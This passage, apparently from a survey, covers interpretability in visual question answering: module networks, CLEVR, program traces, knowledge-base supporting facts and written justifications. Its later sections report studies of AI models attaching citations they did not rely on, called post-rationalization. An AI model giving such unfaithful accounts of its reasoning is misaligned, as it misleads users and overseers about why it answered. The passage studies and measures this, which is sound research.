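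The modules, which are the readable part, scored 42.7% alone on the 2015 benchmark's test-dev set. The question-only network scored 48.8%, and the two together scored 54.8%. Adding the modules to the question-only network lowered the score slightly on yes/no questions, from 78.2% to 77.7%, but raised it from 26.6% to 39.3% on questions whose answer was not yes, no or a number.

### CLEVR: pictures whose right steps are known

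Datasets of photographs and crowd-written questions let researchers check a model's answer but did not record the steps it should have taken. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) introduced a dataset that records those steps. The dataset is named partly after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching.

CLEVR has 100,000 computer-drawn images of three to ten objects. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, large or small, metal or rubber, in one of eight colors. The software that drew each image also stored a list of its objects with their properties and positions. Software also wrote almost a million questions from 90 templates. Each question comes with the program that answers it. For "How many red things are there?" the program is count(filter_color(red, scene())), which takes everything in the scene, keeps the red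 things and counts them. Running it on the stored list gives the correct answer.

This lets researchers separately check a model's answer against the correct answer, its plan against the correct program, and each step's output against the objects it should have picked out.

Johnson and colleagues also made the answers hard to guess. They sampled questions so that the answers within each template were roughly equally common, and threw out questions with needless parts, such as one that refers to "the cube to the right of the sphere" when there is only one cube. A network that received only the question scored 47%, the stacked attention network scored 68.5%, and people scored 92.6%. On questions that ask whether two objects share a property, every model in the original study scored near chance (50%).

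Even here, a right answer doesn't show that a model carried out every step. "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" can be answered without finding the cylinder if all the cubes in the picture are brown. Johnson and colleagues reduced each program to the shortest version that still gave the right answer for that picture. The models' accuracy on questions about an object's properties fell as this shortest version got longer, but had no clear relation to the length of the full program. They also warned against treating a high CLEVR score as a goal in itself, since a hand-written system built around the rules of this small world could do well and be useless elsewhere.

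### Learning the plan and redesigning the steps

The hand-written parsing rules often failed on CLEVR's long questions. They produced nothing usable for 28.9% of a sample, compared with 7.8% of questions from the 2015 benchmark, and in those cases the model fell back on a default network. Later systems replaced the rules with a network that learns to write the program.

Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, trained such a network in two stages. It first imitated expert layouts derived from CLEVR's own programs, then tried other layouts and kept changes that improved its answers. Accuracy was 78.9% after the first stage and 83.7% after the second. The original module network scored 72.1% with the same expert layouts.

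Their modules still passed heat maps to each other, but each one also selected which words of the question to use. In one example, the module that should find a "metallic red thing" also put weight on the word "right". Hu and colleagues suggest that this let the module concentrate on the left half of the picture, because a later module would look to the right of whatever it found. They present this as useful flexibility, but for someone reading the program, it means that a step called "find" also did part of the next step's work.

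*Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) moved further towards accuracy and away from readability. One network translates the question into a program, and an "execution engine" assembles a module for each of its functions. All the modules have the same general-purpose design and pass each other a grid of 25,088 unnamed numbers instead of a heat map, so the program is the only part that a person can read directly. The model scored 96.9% when it trained on the programs for all 700,000 questions and 95.4% with only 18,000 of them, outperforming people both times.

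Johnson and colleagues inspected the modules with gradient-based heat maps, which highlighted the right objects. In *Transparency by Design* (2018), Mascharka, Tran and colleagues showed a weakness in this evidence. They drew a map for a step that located a brown cylinder, then changed a later step from identifying color to identifying size. The map for the earlier step changed, although that step's output did not. Gradients are computed backwards from the answer, so the map for one step depends on all the steps after it.

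Mascharka and colleagues returned to modules that pass only heat maps and designed each module for its job. The "and" module takes the smaller of two heat-map values at each position and the "or" module takes the larger, so neither needs training. Relational modules can use the whole picture. The weights in a heat map do not have to add up to 1, because that rule would give each car a weight of 0.5 in a picture with two cars and 1 in a picture with one.

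They also tested the maps on 1,000 new images and 10,000 questions, checking whether the centre of each highlighted region fell on an object that the step should have picked out. Precision is the share of highlighted regions that were right, and recall is the share of right objects that the step highlighted. The first version had a recall of 0.86 but a precision of 0.41, mostly because of faint highlights on the background. A small penalty on unnecessary highlighting raised precision to 0.90 and recall to 0.92, and a finer grid raised them to 0.98 and 0.99. CLEVR accuracy rose from 98.7% to 99.1%.

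This is the best evidence that the steps of a module network can do what they are named for, because the researchers compared them with known objects and used the faults they found to fix the model. The test covered the modules that locate objects by their properties, but the modules that read off the final property output unlabelled numbers, which another network turns into an answer.

In Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, the steps are ordinary Python code. One network turns the picture into a list of objects, another turns the question into a program, and the code runs the program on the list. Suppose the list is:

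| Object | Size | Color | Material | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large | red | metal | cube |
| 2 | small | blue | rubber | sphere |
| 3 | small | red | rubber | cylinder |

For "What shape is the small red thing?" the code starts with objects 1, 2 and 3, keeps the small ones (2 and 3), then the red one (3), and looks up its shape, which is "cylinder". None of these steps is hidden or learned, and a step called filter_color can only filter by color.

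The system scored 99.8% with only 270 annotated programs, three for each template, although it also needed 4,000 pictures with every object outlined and labelled. Yi and colleagues also compared its programs with those of the earlier program generator, which recovered only about half of the right programs after training on 9,000 annotated ones. Johnson and colleagues had reported 88.6% correct answers for that amount of training. Some mismatches may be harmless, because different programs can be equivalent. But in the examples that Yi and colleagues show, the earlier model wrote a long wrong program and still reached the right answer, so a program can be readable but incorrect.

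| System | What passes between steps | Annotated programs in training | CLEVR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreas and colleagues, with expert layouts | heat maps | all | 72.1% |
| Hu and colleagues | heat maps | all | 83.7% |
| Johnson and colleagues | grids of unnamed numbers | all | 96.9% |
| Mascharka and colleagues | mostly heat maps | all | 99.1% |
| Yi and colleagues | lists of objects, words, numbers | 270 | 99.8% |

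### Checking the modules against their names

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, used photographs to run the test that the module network papers had mostly replaced with example pictures. Their dataset was NLVR2, where a model receives two photographs and a sentence and decides whether the sentence is true. For "All the dogs are black", the program counts the dogs, counts the black dogs, and checks whether the numbers are equal.

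Their model starts from LXMERT, a network that processes the sentence together with 36 candidate boxes around objects in each photograph. Every find or filter step gives each box a probability, which should be high for the boxes that fit the step's name. The researchers gave the model the correct programs, so any fault had to lie in how it carried out the steps.

Experts then drew the correct boxes for every step in 536 examples. A step's output counted as right if a box with a probability above 0.5 overlapped a correct box sufficiently. From precision *P* and recall *R* the researchers computed

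$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For example, if a picture shows four dogs and find[dogs] picks three boxes, two of them on separate dogs, then *P* is 2/3, *R* is 1/2 and $F_1$ is 0.57. The highest possible average was 0.89, because the candidate boxes did not always include the right ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Agreement of steps with their names ($F_1$) |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT without modules | 71.7% | no steps to check |
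| Modules, flexible counting | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Modules, counting by adding probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Modules, restricted learned counting | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, each step sees only its own words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same as restricted counting, with find and filter trained first | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Restricted counting with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The steps of the most accurate module network rarely did what their names described. In one case, its find module gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes, but the count module still returned the correct number, three.

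The cause was the design of the count module. The flexible version receives the visual features of the boxes as well as their probabilities, so it can learn to recognise the objects itself. Training on true/false answers then does little to make find accurate. The simplest alternative just adds up the probabilities, so its count can be right only if find is right. But 20 boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to one object that isn't there. A restricted version with fewer than 300 adjustable numbers learns to ignore unlikely and overlapping boxes, but still doesn't receive the visual features.

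Information also leaked between steps through the word vectors. LXMERT's vector for "car" in "red car" can carry information about "red", so find[car] may learn to find only red cars, which makes filter[red] redundant. Subramanian and colleagues blanked out all the words except the ones a step was supposed to use. After this change, find[llamas] found the llamas for a sentence about llamas eating. It had previously found none, presumably because the model was searching for eating llamas and there were none.

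The remaining change was to pretrain the find and filter modules on another dataset that has labelled boxes. Together with restricted counting and the word change, this raised agreement from 0.11 to 0.47 but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

Even the best score is only about half of what was possible. Some of the shortfall comes from poor vision rather than from steps doing the wrong job. The best model's find module averaged 0.71 for dogs, which are common in the data, and 0.05 for safety pins. The score doesn't distinguish a module that looks for safety pins and misses them from one that does something else entirely. The best model also scored higher than the flexible model on a more lenient measure of precision, 0.62 to 0.25, though the size of the gap depends on the measure.

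The researchers repeated the study on DROP, a set of questions about written passages, and found the same bypass that Andreas and colleagues had built in deliberately. Adding a module that could take the answer straight from the passage raised the model's score from 60.8 to 63.5, but the behavior of the other steps matched their names less well.

Evidence is mixed on whether faithful reasoning steps help a model with unfamiliar questions. They did not help on photographs, where the least faithful model tended to do best on programs longer than those it had trained on. On written passages, training the steps directly raised the score on new kinds of comparison from 32.3 to 78.3. These experiments were small and don't settle the question.

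### Photographs and human questions

The standing objection to this work is that its success was limited to images of colored blocks. On the 2015 benchmark, Hu and colleagues' model scored 64.9%, against 64.7% for the 2016 challenge winner with the same image features. Its plans were readable but made almost no difference to accuracy. On NLVR2, as the table shows, no module network beat the model without modules.

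Accuracy on CLEVR also depended on how the questions were worded. Johnson and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to write their own questions about CLEVR images, using only answers that occur in CLEVR. Their program generator scored 54.0% on these questions and 66.6% after further training on them. Yi and colleagues' system reached at most 67.8%. The images were as simple as before, so the drop of about 30 points came from the language. People used words that the templates lacked and asked questions that needed operations no module could perform. For example, "What color is the object with a unique shape?" needs a step that picks out unique shapes, which the model lacked.

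Yi and colleagues could describe a CLEVR scene completely with a few columns because the dataset's designers had decided what a scene could contain. Photographs are harder, because no one can list in advance every column they would need. A question may be about whether a woman looks tired or whether the milk has gone off, and a fact with no column can't affect the answer. Outside CLEVR, a module network did still outperform stacked attention on VQA-CP.

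### Programs written by a language model

Large language models offered a way around both the missing modules and the shortage of annotated programs. In *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023), Codex, a version of GPT-3 for writing code, writes a Python program for each question. Codex receives the question and a list of functions with short descriptions, but not the image. The functions call existing vision models that find objects, check a property, estimate depth or answer a simple question about part of the picture. Another function queries GPT-3 when the program needs general knowledge.

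Asked how many muffins each child can have "for it to be fair", the system wrote a program equivalent to this:

```
muffins = image.find("muffin")
kids = image.find("kid")
answer = len(muffins) // len(kids)
```

When asked how many muffins each child could have for it to be fair, ViperGPT found eight muffins and two children, and answered 4. It had no module for fairness, but Codex, which wrote the program, had learned from ordinary text and code that a fair share means dividing equally. Visual Programming, a contemporary system, also has a language model write the steps, but as a simpler list of instructions instead of full Python.

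Surís and colleagues did not train their system for any of the tasks they tested. On GQA, which has multi-step questions about photographs, it scored 48.1%, while BLIP-2, the vision-language model it calls for simple questions, scored 44.7% alone. On OK-VQA, which needs outside knowledge, the system scored 51.9% and BLIP-2 scored 45.9%. Writing a program therefore got better results from the same tools. But the best models trained for these benchmarks scored 72.1% on GQA and 58.8% on OK-VQA, so the system only partly answered the objection about photographs. These figures come from tools now several generations old, and Surís and colleagues point out that replacing a tool with a better one improves the system without retraining.

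### What a program trace guarantees

A trace is the program together with the value that each step produced. Surís and colleagues write that running the program with the Python interpreter "guarantees faithfulness by construction", which is true of the steps that Python carries out. If the trace shows that the program found eight muffins and two children and divided the first number by the second, that is how it got the answer 4. Nothing else contributed, unlike in the model that averaged its modules' output with that of a question encoder. If the detector had missed a muffin, the trace would show seven, the answer would be 3, and anyone looking at the picture could find the mistake. They could also predict the answer if there were a third child.

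The guarantee does not cover how the program was written. Codex is a neural network that turns a question into text, and the trace doesn't show why it chose one program over another. If Codex misreads the question, its program runs as written but answers a different question. In Yi and colleagues' system, when a program's steps don't fit together, the code picks a random answer from the possible ones. For a yes/no question, that answer is right about half the time.

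The guarantee also doesn't cover the values that come from vision models. Yi and colleagues trained their system on pictures in which cubes were always gray, blue, brown or yellow and cylinders were always red, green, purple or cyan. On pictures with the colors swapped, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 63.9%, because the network that lists the objects had learned to recognize shape by color. The trace for a red cube could record "cylinder", and a reader could see that this was wrong but not that the color had caused the error. When the researchers retrained the shape recognizer on gray pictures, accuracy on the swapped colors rose to 98.4%. Mascharka and colleagues' more readable modules had the same fault and identified shapes in the swapped colors correctly only 22% of the time.

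How much a trace explains depends on how much work the program leaves to a single call. When ViperGPT was given a question about what the founder of one car's brand would say to the founder of another's, it located the two cars, used BLIP-2 to identify the brands and GPT-3 to name the founders, and then used GPT-3 again to write the remark. The trace shows which cars and names were used, but not how GPT-3 produced the remark from them. A program could also pass the entire question to BLIP-2 in a single line. Its trace would be completely accurate, but would explain no more than the answer-only models did.

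## Knowledge bases: facts offered as reasons

ViperGPT took its outside facts from GPT-3. An older kind of VQA system took them from a knowledge base, a database that stores each fact as a separate entry. An entry is usually a triple of two things and the relation between them, such as (dog, is a, mammal). A query is a triple with a gap in it, so (?x, is a, domesticated animal) returns everything listed as a domesticated animal. DBpedia, the knowledge base used in most of this work, holds facts extracted from Wikipedia.

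In their survey, Wu and colleagues illustrate the need for knowledge bases with the question "How many mammals appear in this image?" A joint embedding model can learn which animals are mammals only if its training questions teach it, and no set of training questions will cover the whole world. A knowledge base already lists which animals are mammals. A system that looks up a fact there can also display it as a reason for its answer with little extra work. The field calls this a supporting fact.

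### From detected objects to a count

*Explicit Knowledge-based Reasoning for Visual Question Answering* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2015) presents Ahab, a system that turns each question into a database query. For example, someone might ask how many mammals are in a photograph of two dogs and a cat on a couch.

1. Detect. Two object detectors, which cover 224 kinds of object between them, mark two dogs, a cat and a couch. Ahab stores the result as triples, such as (image, contains, object 1) and (object 1, name, dog).
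2. Link. Ahab connects each name to the DBpedia entry for the same thing, so "dog" in the picture leads to everything DBpedia holds about dogs.
3. Parse. A text pattern matches the question to the template "How many ⟨concept⟩ in this image?" and extracts the word "mammals". Ahab then looks for a DBpedia entry of that name, using Wikipedia's redirects to cope with synonyms and misspellings.
4. Query. For each object, Ahab checks whether "mammals" is among its categories: `ASK { KB:obj subject/broader?/broader? KB:concept }`. The path goes from the object's entry to a category, and then up to two levels higher. Giraffe, for instance, leads to herbivorous animals, then animals, then zoology.
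5. Count. The dogs and the cat pass and the couch fails, so the answer is 3, and the reason says that there are two dogs and a cat.

Errors can enter at each of the first four steps. The detectors may miss the cat or have no class for an animal in the image. Deer are not among the 224 classes, so a deer may go uncounted, or it may be detected as an antelope, making the count right but the reason wrong, since it includes an animal that isn't there. Wang and colleagues limited the category search to three steps to keep it from reaching very general categories, so a mammal whose entry is more than three steps down isn't counted. Whether a person counts as a mammal depends on how Wikipedia's editors categorized the relevant article.

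Wrongly included objects are easier to spot than wrongly omitted ones. The reason lists the objects that passed the check, so a couch counted as a mammal would stand out, but a reader would have to compare the list with the photograph to notice a missing object.

### What Ahab's score measures

Five examiners graded the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing whether a program or a person had written them, and grades above 3 counted as correct. Ahab got 69.6%, people got 92.0%, and an LSTM model that predicted answers directly from the image and question got 36.2%. The 2016 survey by Wu and colleagues gives 44.5% for the LSTM. Ahab got only 56.1% on counting questions like the one about mammals, and Wang and colleagues blame the object detectors for most of its trouble with questions about what is visible.

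The test favoured Ahab. Five people wrote the 2,402 questions, about 700 images, by filling in 23 templates, the same ones that Ahab's text patterns recognise. The LSTM had trained on the ordinary VQA benchmark, which doesn't ask for lists of an animal's close relatives, and it scored zero on several question types of this kind. Some types also had very few questions. Ahab outperformed people by 75% to 50% at listing things introduced in the same year as an object, but on only four questions.

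Ahab gave reasons for 45% of the questions, and the examiners judged more than 80% of these reasons correct. The other questions were purely visual, and the researchers thought a reason for them would amount to saying that the pixels are brown. The examiners judged only whether the reasons were plausible. The argument that they are also faithful is that Ahab takes each reason from the same path through the database that produced the answer. But some paths explain little, such as those for deciding whether an image is "related to" a concept. Ahab counts the Wikipedia entries that connect the two indirectly, adds 50 if there is a direct link, and answers yes if the total is above 50.

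### FVQA and the supporting fact

The same group then dropped the templates for *FVQA* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2016). For each question, one of 38 volunteers chose an image, something visible in it and a related fact, then wrote a question that needs both the image and the fact. The dataset has 5,826 questions, each recorded with its supporting fact. The facts came from the knowledge bases DBpedia, ConceptNet (everyday facts, such as what things are used for) and WebChild (comparisons, such as which of two things is faster).

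An LSTM sorts each question into one of 32 query types. For "Which animal in this image is able to climb trees?" the type says that the relation is "capable of", that the question concerns an object, and that the answer is in the image. The query then returns everything that the detected animals can do: dogs play frisbee, cats chase rats, cats climb trees. The system keeps the fact whose words best match the question's keywords, according to the score

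$$s = \frac{|W_Y \cap W_Q|}{|W_Y \cup W_Q|}$$

where $W_Q$ is the set of keywords and $W_Y$ the set of words in the fact, both reduced to their basic forms. "Climbing trees" shares both its words with "climb trees" and scores 1. "Chasing rats" shares none and scores 0. The answer is "cat", and the supporting fact is that cats can climb trees.

The system answered 56.91% correctly, compared with 22.97% for an LSTM model and 77.99% for people. (The survey's figures, 58.19% and 23.37%, date from 2016, before the paper's revision.) The fairer comparison is with Lu and colleagues' co-attention network, which reached 43.14% after extra training on the VQA benchmark. The system scored 66.32% when the answer was something in the picture but only 12.39% when it came from the knowledge base.

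The system's supporting fact matched the recorded one only 41.12% of the time. Its answer was right 56.91% of the time, so more than a quarter of its correct answers must have come with some other fact. That fact may have been just as good, because a knowledge base can state the same thing in several ways, or it may have led to the right object by luck. The scores don't separate the two cases.

The displayed facts are most useful when the answer is wrong. Asked which animal in a picture can rest standing up, the system answered "people" and gave the fact that people can stand up for themselves. The detectors had missed the horse. Asked which object chills food, it answered "oven" and gave the fact that an oven is a device to heat food. A reader can see at a glance that both answers are wrong and roughly how they came about, which would not be possible with an answer-only model.

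### Knowledge that leaves no trace

Outside knowledge can also enter a model as one more list of numbers. In *Ask Me Anything* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2015), a network predicts which of 256 attributes fit the picture, such as "umbrella", "beach" and "sunny", and another writes five captions. The system looks up the five likeliest attributes in DBpedia and retrieves a paragraph about each. Doc2Vec, a method that turns a text of any length into a vector of fixed length, reduces the paragraphs to 500 numbers. An LSTM then receives the three sources together, before the first word of the question:

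$$x_0 = [\,W_a V_{\text{att}},\; W_c V_{\text{cap}},\; W_k V_{\text{know}}\,]$$

$V_{\text{att}}$, $V_{\text{cap}}$ and $V_{\text{know}}$ are the vectors for attributes, captions and knowledge, and the *W*'s are tables of weights. The model then writes its answer one word at a time.

When asked why people in a beach image have umbrellas, the model answered "shade". One of the retrieved paragraphs mentions that large umbrellas often provide shade on a sunny beach. That sentence cannbe assumed to be the reason for the answer, because the model received only a vector that blends its paragraph with four others. The question also had no effect on what the system retrieved, since the lookup depends only on the attributes. *Straight to the Facts* (2018), which proposes a later method for FVQA, lists the lack of explicit reasoning as a drawback of this design.

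The knowledge did help, though less than the headline figure suggests. These are the scores on the VQA validation set:

| What the LSTM receives | "Why" questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image features | 3.04% | 44.93% |
| Attributes | 7.77% | 51.60% |
| Attributes and captions | 9.63% | 55.04% |
| Attributes and DBpedia text | 11.88% | 53.79% |
| All three | 13.53% | 55.96% |

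Wu and colleagues stress the "why" questions, where accuracy rose from 7.77% to 13.53%. Part of that gain came from the captions. Adding DBpedia to a model that already had attributes and captions raised accuracy by 3.9 points on "why" questions and by less than one point overall. They also point out that a model can answer "What is the color of the stop sign?" from the knowledge base alone, so an outside fact can work as a shortcut, like a language prior.

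### Weighted rules on top of a network

Aditya, Yang and Baral (2018), in *Explicit Reasoning over End-to-End Neural Architectures for Visual Question Answering*, tried to keep the accuracy of a neural network and the readable facts. Lu and colleagues' co-attention network proposes answers with probabilities, and a set of logical rules then revises the ranking. A captioning program describes parts of the picture, and a parser turns the captions into triples such as (crosses, on top of, building). Similarities between words, taken from word vectors and in one version also from ConceptNet, measure how closely each proposed answer relates to what is in the picture.

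The rules are written in probabilistic soft logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. If two conditions have the values 0.9 and 0.8, their conjunction has the value 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. A rule that draws a conclusion from them is satisfied when the conclusion's value is at least 0.7. If the conclusion's value is 0.4, the rule is violated by 0.3, and the penalty is 0.3 times the rule's weight. The program looks for the values that minimize the total penalty. The sum of the answers' values is capped, so raising one answer's value can require lowering another's.

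In one picture with a partly hidden building, the network answered "church". The rules favored "barn", because barns are associated with the horses and the fence in the captions. Aditya and colleagues worried that common-sense rules would bias the system towards "barn" for every building near horses, so they tested a picture of a real church. The system answered correctly and cited the crosses on top of the building. This was the right check to make, but it is a single example.

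Across the questions that ask for a specific kind of thing, such as a sport or a brand, accuracy was 48.58% with the rules and 48.49% without them. The rules lowered accuracy on questions about color. The case for the method therefore depends on the evidence it gives for its answers, and Aditya and colleagues concede that measuring the quality of that evidence "is still an open problem". The rules also take the network's own probability for an answer as a starting value, so when the network is already confident of "barn", the system will list the horses and the fence as evidence even though the answer didn't need them.

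### A true fact that changed nothing

One FVQA question asks what the red object on the ground can be used for. The answer is firefighting, and the supporting fact is that a fire hydrant can be used for fighting fires. Suppose a current vision-language model receives this fact with the picture, answers "firefighting" and cites the fact. The model would probably give the same answer without being given the fact, since most people know what hydrants are for. So the model may not have used the fact it cited, even though the fact is true, relevant and fully justifies the answer.

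The removal test alone can't show what a model relied on, because the model may have a fallback, as Salazar and colleagues found when they blocked routes inside a network. If someone deletes the same fact from FVQA's knowledge base, the query may find another entry, such as one about putting out fires, and return the same answer. But FVQA, unlike a neural network, keeps a record showing that it selected the first fact on the first run.

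For a person who just wants to know what hydrants are for, a true sentence seems to be a good reason to believe that one answer, no matter how the model arrived at it. Whether the model used the source matters when the source is wrong or out of date and is later corrected. A user who believes the answer came from the cited page will expect a corrected page to give a corrected answer, but a model that answers from memory will keep giving the old answer while citing the corrected page.

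### Knowledge from language models and retrieved pages

Explicit queries worked for questions that fit 23 templates or 32 query types. *OK-VQA* (2019) introduced a benchmark without a fixed knowledge base. It has 14,055 questions on 14,031 photographs, according to Kuang and colleagues, and existing VQA models did much worse on it than on ordinary benchmarks. Later systems answered such questions using knowledge stored in a language model's weights, text retrieved from a large collection, or both. *CC-VQA* (2026) uses newer, larger benchmarks. One of them, InfoSeek, has 1.3 million question-image pairs, and the system uses 100,000 Wikipedia articles to help answer its questions.

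When a system can use both retrieved text and a model's own knowledge, it is unclear which one an answer came from. In *WikiSeeker* (2026), a component called the Inspector checks whether the retrieved text contains the necessary evidence. If it does, the Inspector passes it on, and otherwise the vision-language model answers from its own knowledge. A user could at least learn which route the system took. But for one set of training examples, a text counted as adequate if it came from the right article and a language model given the text produced the right answer. A language model that could produce the answer without the text would meet the second condition with any text.

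Other systems attach citations. In *MAVIS* (2025), a benchmark for long answers to visual questions, the model writes search queries, receives documents, and produces an answer with numbered references. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if its source supports the sentence, and faithful if the model actually relied on that source. (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents.) They use the term post-rationalization for a model answering from prior belief and then adding a source that fits, and they found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

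In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated their experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model answers a question from five text passages and cites one for each sentence of its answer. The researchers then copy four words of a sentence into a passage that the sentence did not cite, and run the model again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the article on Ledger was still among the passages.

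The citation moved to the altered passage in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, or about one in eight overall. On a set based on web pages, it moved in 2.9% of cases. Three other models, which started from the same model and were trained with rewards for correct answers, did no better. The experiment could only detect changes of about seven points or more, so a smaller improvement remains possible.

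Khan and Bhuyan also show how such tests can mislead. When they planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, the model cited that passage 79% to 90% of the time. It had cited the passage every time before the planting, so the high rate isn't evidence that the planted words drew the citations. Their main figure has limits too. The altered cartoon summary now contains the words about Ledger, so citing it is a poor choice but not a baseless one. A citation that stays in place may still accompany an answer from memory. The test shows that some citations follow matching words, but it doesn't measure how many answers used no passage at all.

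All of this concerns text. *MMLongCite* (2025) describes the study of citations to images as still in its infancy. For scanned documents and slides, *DocAttriBench* (2026) tests the evidence more directly by covering up the region marked as supporting an answer. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this made the answer less likely in 98.8% of cases. The average log-likelihood per token fell by 0.914, which reduces a typical token's probability to about 40% of its original value. Covering a random region of the same size reduced it to about 79%. So the marked evidence usually matters for documents, perhaps because a model can't recall what a particular slide shows the way it can recall who played the Joker.

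That result concerns whether the region matters, not whether a model will point to it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MCite-RL*, describe models that draw the box around too much or too little, or that find a matching number in an unrelated part of the page. They trained a model with a reward for the overlap between its box and the correct one, measured as the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of equal size that share half their area score 1/3. The trained model's overlap was on average 26.16% higher than a plain retrieval system's, and its answer accuracy was 5.89% higher.

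The reward compares the model's box with a human annotation, so it teaches the model to point to the right place, whether or not the answer came from there. The cropping process gives a better reason to trust the citation. The model crops the page step by step, then produces the answer and the citation together from the last crop. If it sees only that crop at the end, anything it reads from the page in that step lies inside the crop, though it could still answer from what it remembers from training.

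## Explanations given with the answer: pointing and written justification

Instead of citing a source, people usually explain an answer about a picture more simply, by pointing at part of it or saying a sentence that begins with "because". In 2016, researchers began building VQA systems that point and give reasons in this way, mostly by training them on human explanations.

### Why people wanted explanations

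Programs that generate explanations are much older than VQA. *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) mentions medical software from the 1970s and teaching programs from the 2000s, most of which filled in ready-made templates.

Researchers gave several reasons for wanting VQA models to explain their answers. Goyal and colleagues hoped explanations would build trust and help users notice when a model was about to fail. Wu and Mooney (2018), in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, wanted users to trust a system for the right reasons, not just because it sounded convincing. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded their work through its explainable AI programme. Kabir, Haque and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms*, present written explanations as a way to check that a model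 didn't exploit biases in its data.

*VQA-E* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2018) points out that a heat map is useless to a blind person. *Interpretable Visual Question Answering Referring to Outside Knowledge* (Zhu, Togo and colleagues, 2023) stresses medical diagnosis and defect detection, where mistakes have serious consequences. *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) gives a legal motive, citing the European Union's data protection regulation, which mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached".

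These purposes call for different explanations. A blind user who wants to know more about a photograph benefits from any true and relevant sentence. A developer looking for a bias needs to know how the model reached its answer, and a sentence that gives a better reason than the one the model used will hide the bias.

### Describing, justifying and reporting

One of Park and colleagues' examples is a photograph of motorcycles with a "Vancouver police" banner and the question "Can these people arrest someone?" Suppose a model answers "yes". Three quite different sentences could accompany that answer:

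- "There are people with motorcycles" describes the image. It would be equally true if the question had been about the weather.
- "They are Vancouver police" justifies the answer, because it gives a reason to believe that "yes" is right.
- "Most training questions that began with 'Can these people' had the answer 'yes'" reports what the model relied on, if that is in fact how it got the answer.

The last sentence is invented, but models with strong language priors do behave like this. Anyone can check the description and the justification against the photograph, but checking the report takes experiments on the model. A justification is also a true report if the model recognised the banner and answered "yes" because of it, but the wording would be the same if it hadn't.

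### Answering first and explaining afterwards

Goyal and colleagues paired each question with a second picture for which the answer is different, then used the pairs to train a model that explains by contrast. If asked the color of a fire hydrant, the model should answer "red" and add "unlike this", with a photograph of a hydrant in another color.

The model multiplies an image vector and a question vector, as the 2015 joint embedding model does, and one set of layers turns the result into an answer. Another set receives an answer and 24 photographs similar to the original, and gives each photograph a score *S*. Training raises the score of the photograph *I′* that a worker picked until it is ahead of every other candidate $I_i$ by a margin *M*:

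$$L = -\log p(A \mid I, Q) + \lambda \sum_i \max\big(0,\ M - (S(I') - S(I_i))\big)$$

With a margin of 1, if the worker's photograph scores 0.7 and another scores 0.5, that pair adds 0.8 to the sum. The pair adds nothing if the worker's photograph scores at least 1 higher than the other.

The worker's photograph was among the model's top five 43.39% of the time, compared with 20.79% for a random order. But ranking the photographs only by similarity to the original, without using the question, scored 42.84%, so the explaining layers had learned almost nothing beyond picking a similar picture. Another method asked a VQA model which photograph was least likely to have the original answer. This method most directly reflects the model's own predictions, but it matched people's choices only 21.65% of the time, barely above chance. The worker's choice isn't the only good one, so these percentages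 are a rough guide.

The training formula does not require the answering layers to give a different answer for the photograph that the explaining layers choose. The model could show a yellow hydrant as a contrast to a red one, yet answer "red" when asked the yellow hydrant's color.

Park and colleagues collected VQA-X to train systems that explain their answers in writing. It has 41,817 explanations for 32,886 question-answer pairs. They avoided questions like "What color is the banana?", whose answers are hard to explain, and preferred questions that a person would need to be at least nine years old to answer. Workers saw the photograph, the question and the answer, and wrote an explanation to follow the word "because". For some of the photographs, other workers outlined the regions that best justified the answer.

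The workers knew the answer and had no model to examine, so they could only write justifications for it. A system trained to imitate their writing learns to write justifications too.

The Pointing and Justification model (PJ-X), trained on VQA-X, first uses an attention model to choose an answer. A second component then takes the image, the question and that answer, computes a new attention map, and writes a one-sentence justification with an LSTM. This component learns only from the workers' sentences, and the outlined regions are used only for testing.

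Judges compared 1,000 of the explanation model's written justifications for correct answers with human ones and rated 45.1% of them as good or better. A version trained on ordinary image captions reached 34.5%, so people notice the difference between describing and justifying. The new attention map also resembled people's outlines more than the answering model's map did, with a rank correlation of 0.34 against 0.22.

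That improvement is in plausibility, because the component that produces the better map runs after the model has chosen its answer. The map marks what would support the answer, which may not be what led to it.

The second component also produces justifications for wrong answers. In a companion dataset about activities, a model wrongly answered "vacuuming", and the component pointed to an object that looked like a vacuum cleaner. Such explanations can help people spot errors. People who were shown the right answer but not the model's answer judged whether the model was correct with 70.0% accuracy when they saw explanations and 57.5% when they did not, probably because an explanation that supports a different answer reveals the mistake.

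### Tying the words to the regions

Wu and Mooney objected that PJ-X produces a "post hoc justification" that doesn't reflect the system's actual processing. They kept the two stages but tried to make the written explanation depend on the same objects as the answer. Their explainer receives the image features as weighted by the answering model's attention, and they trained it only on human explanations that pass a test.

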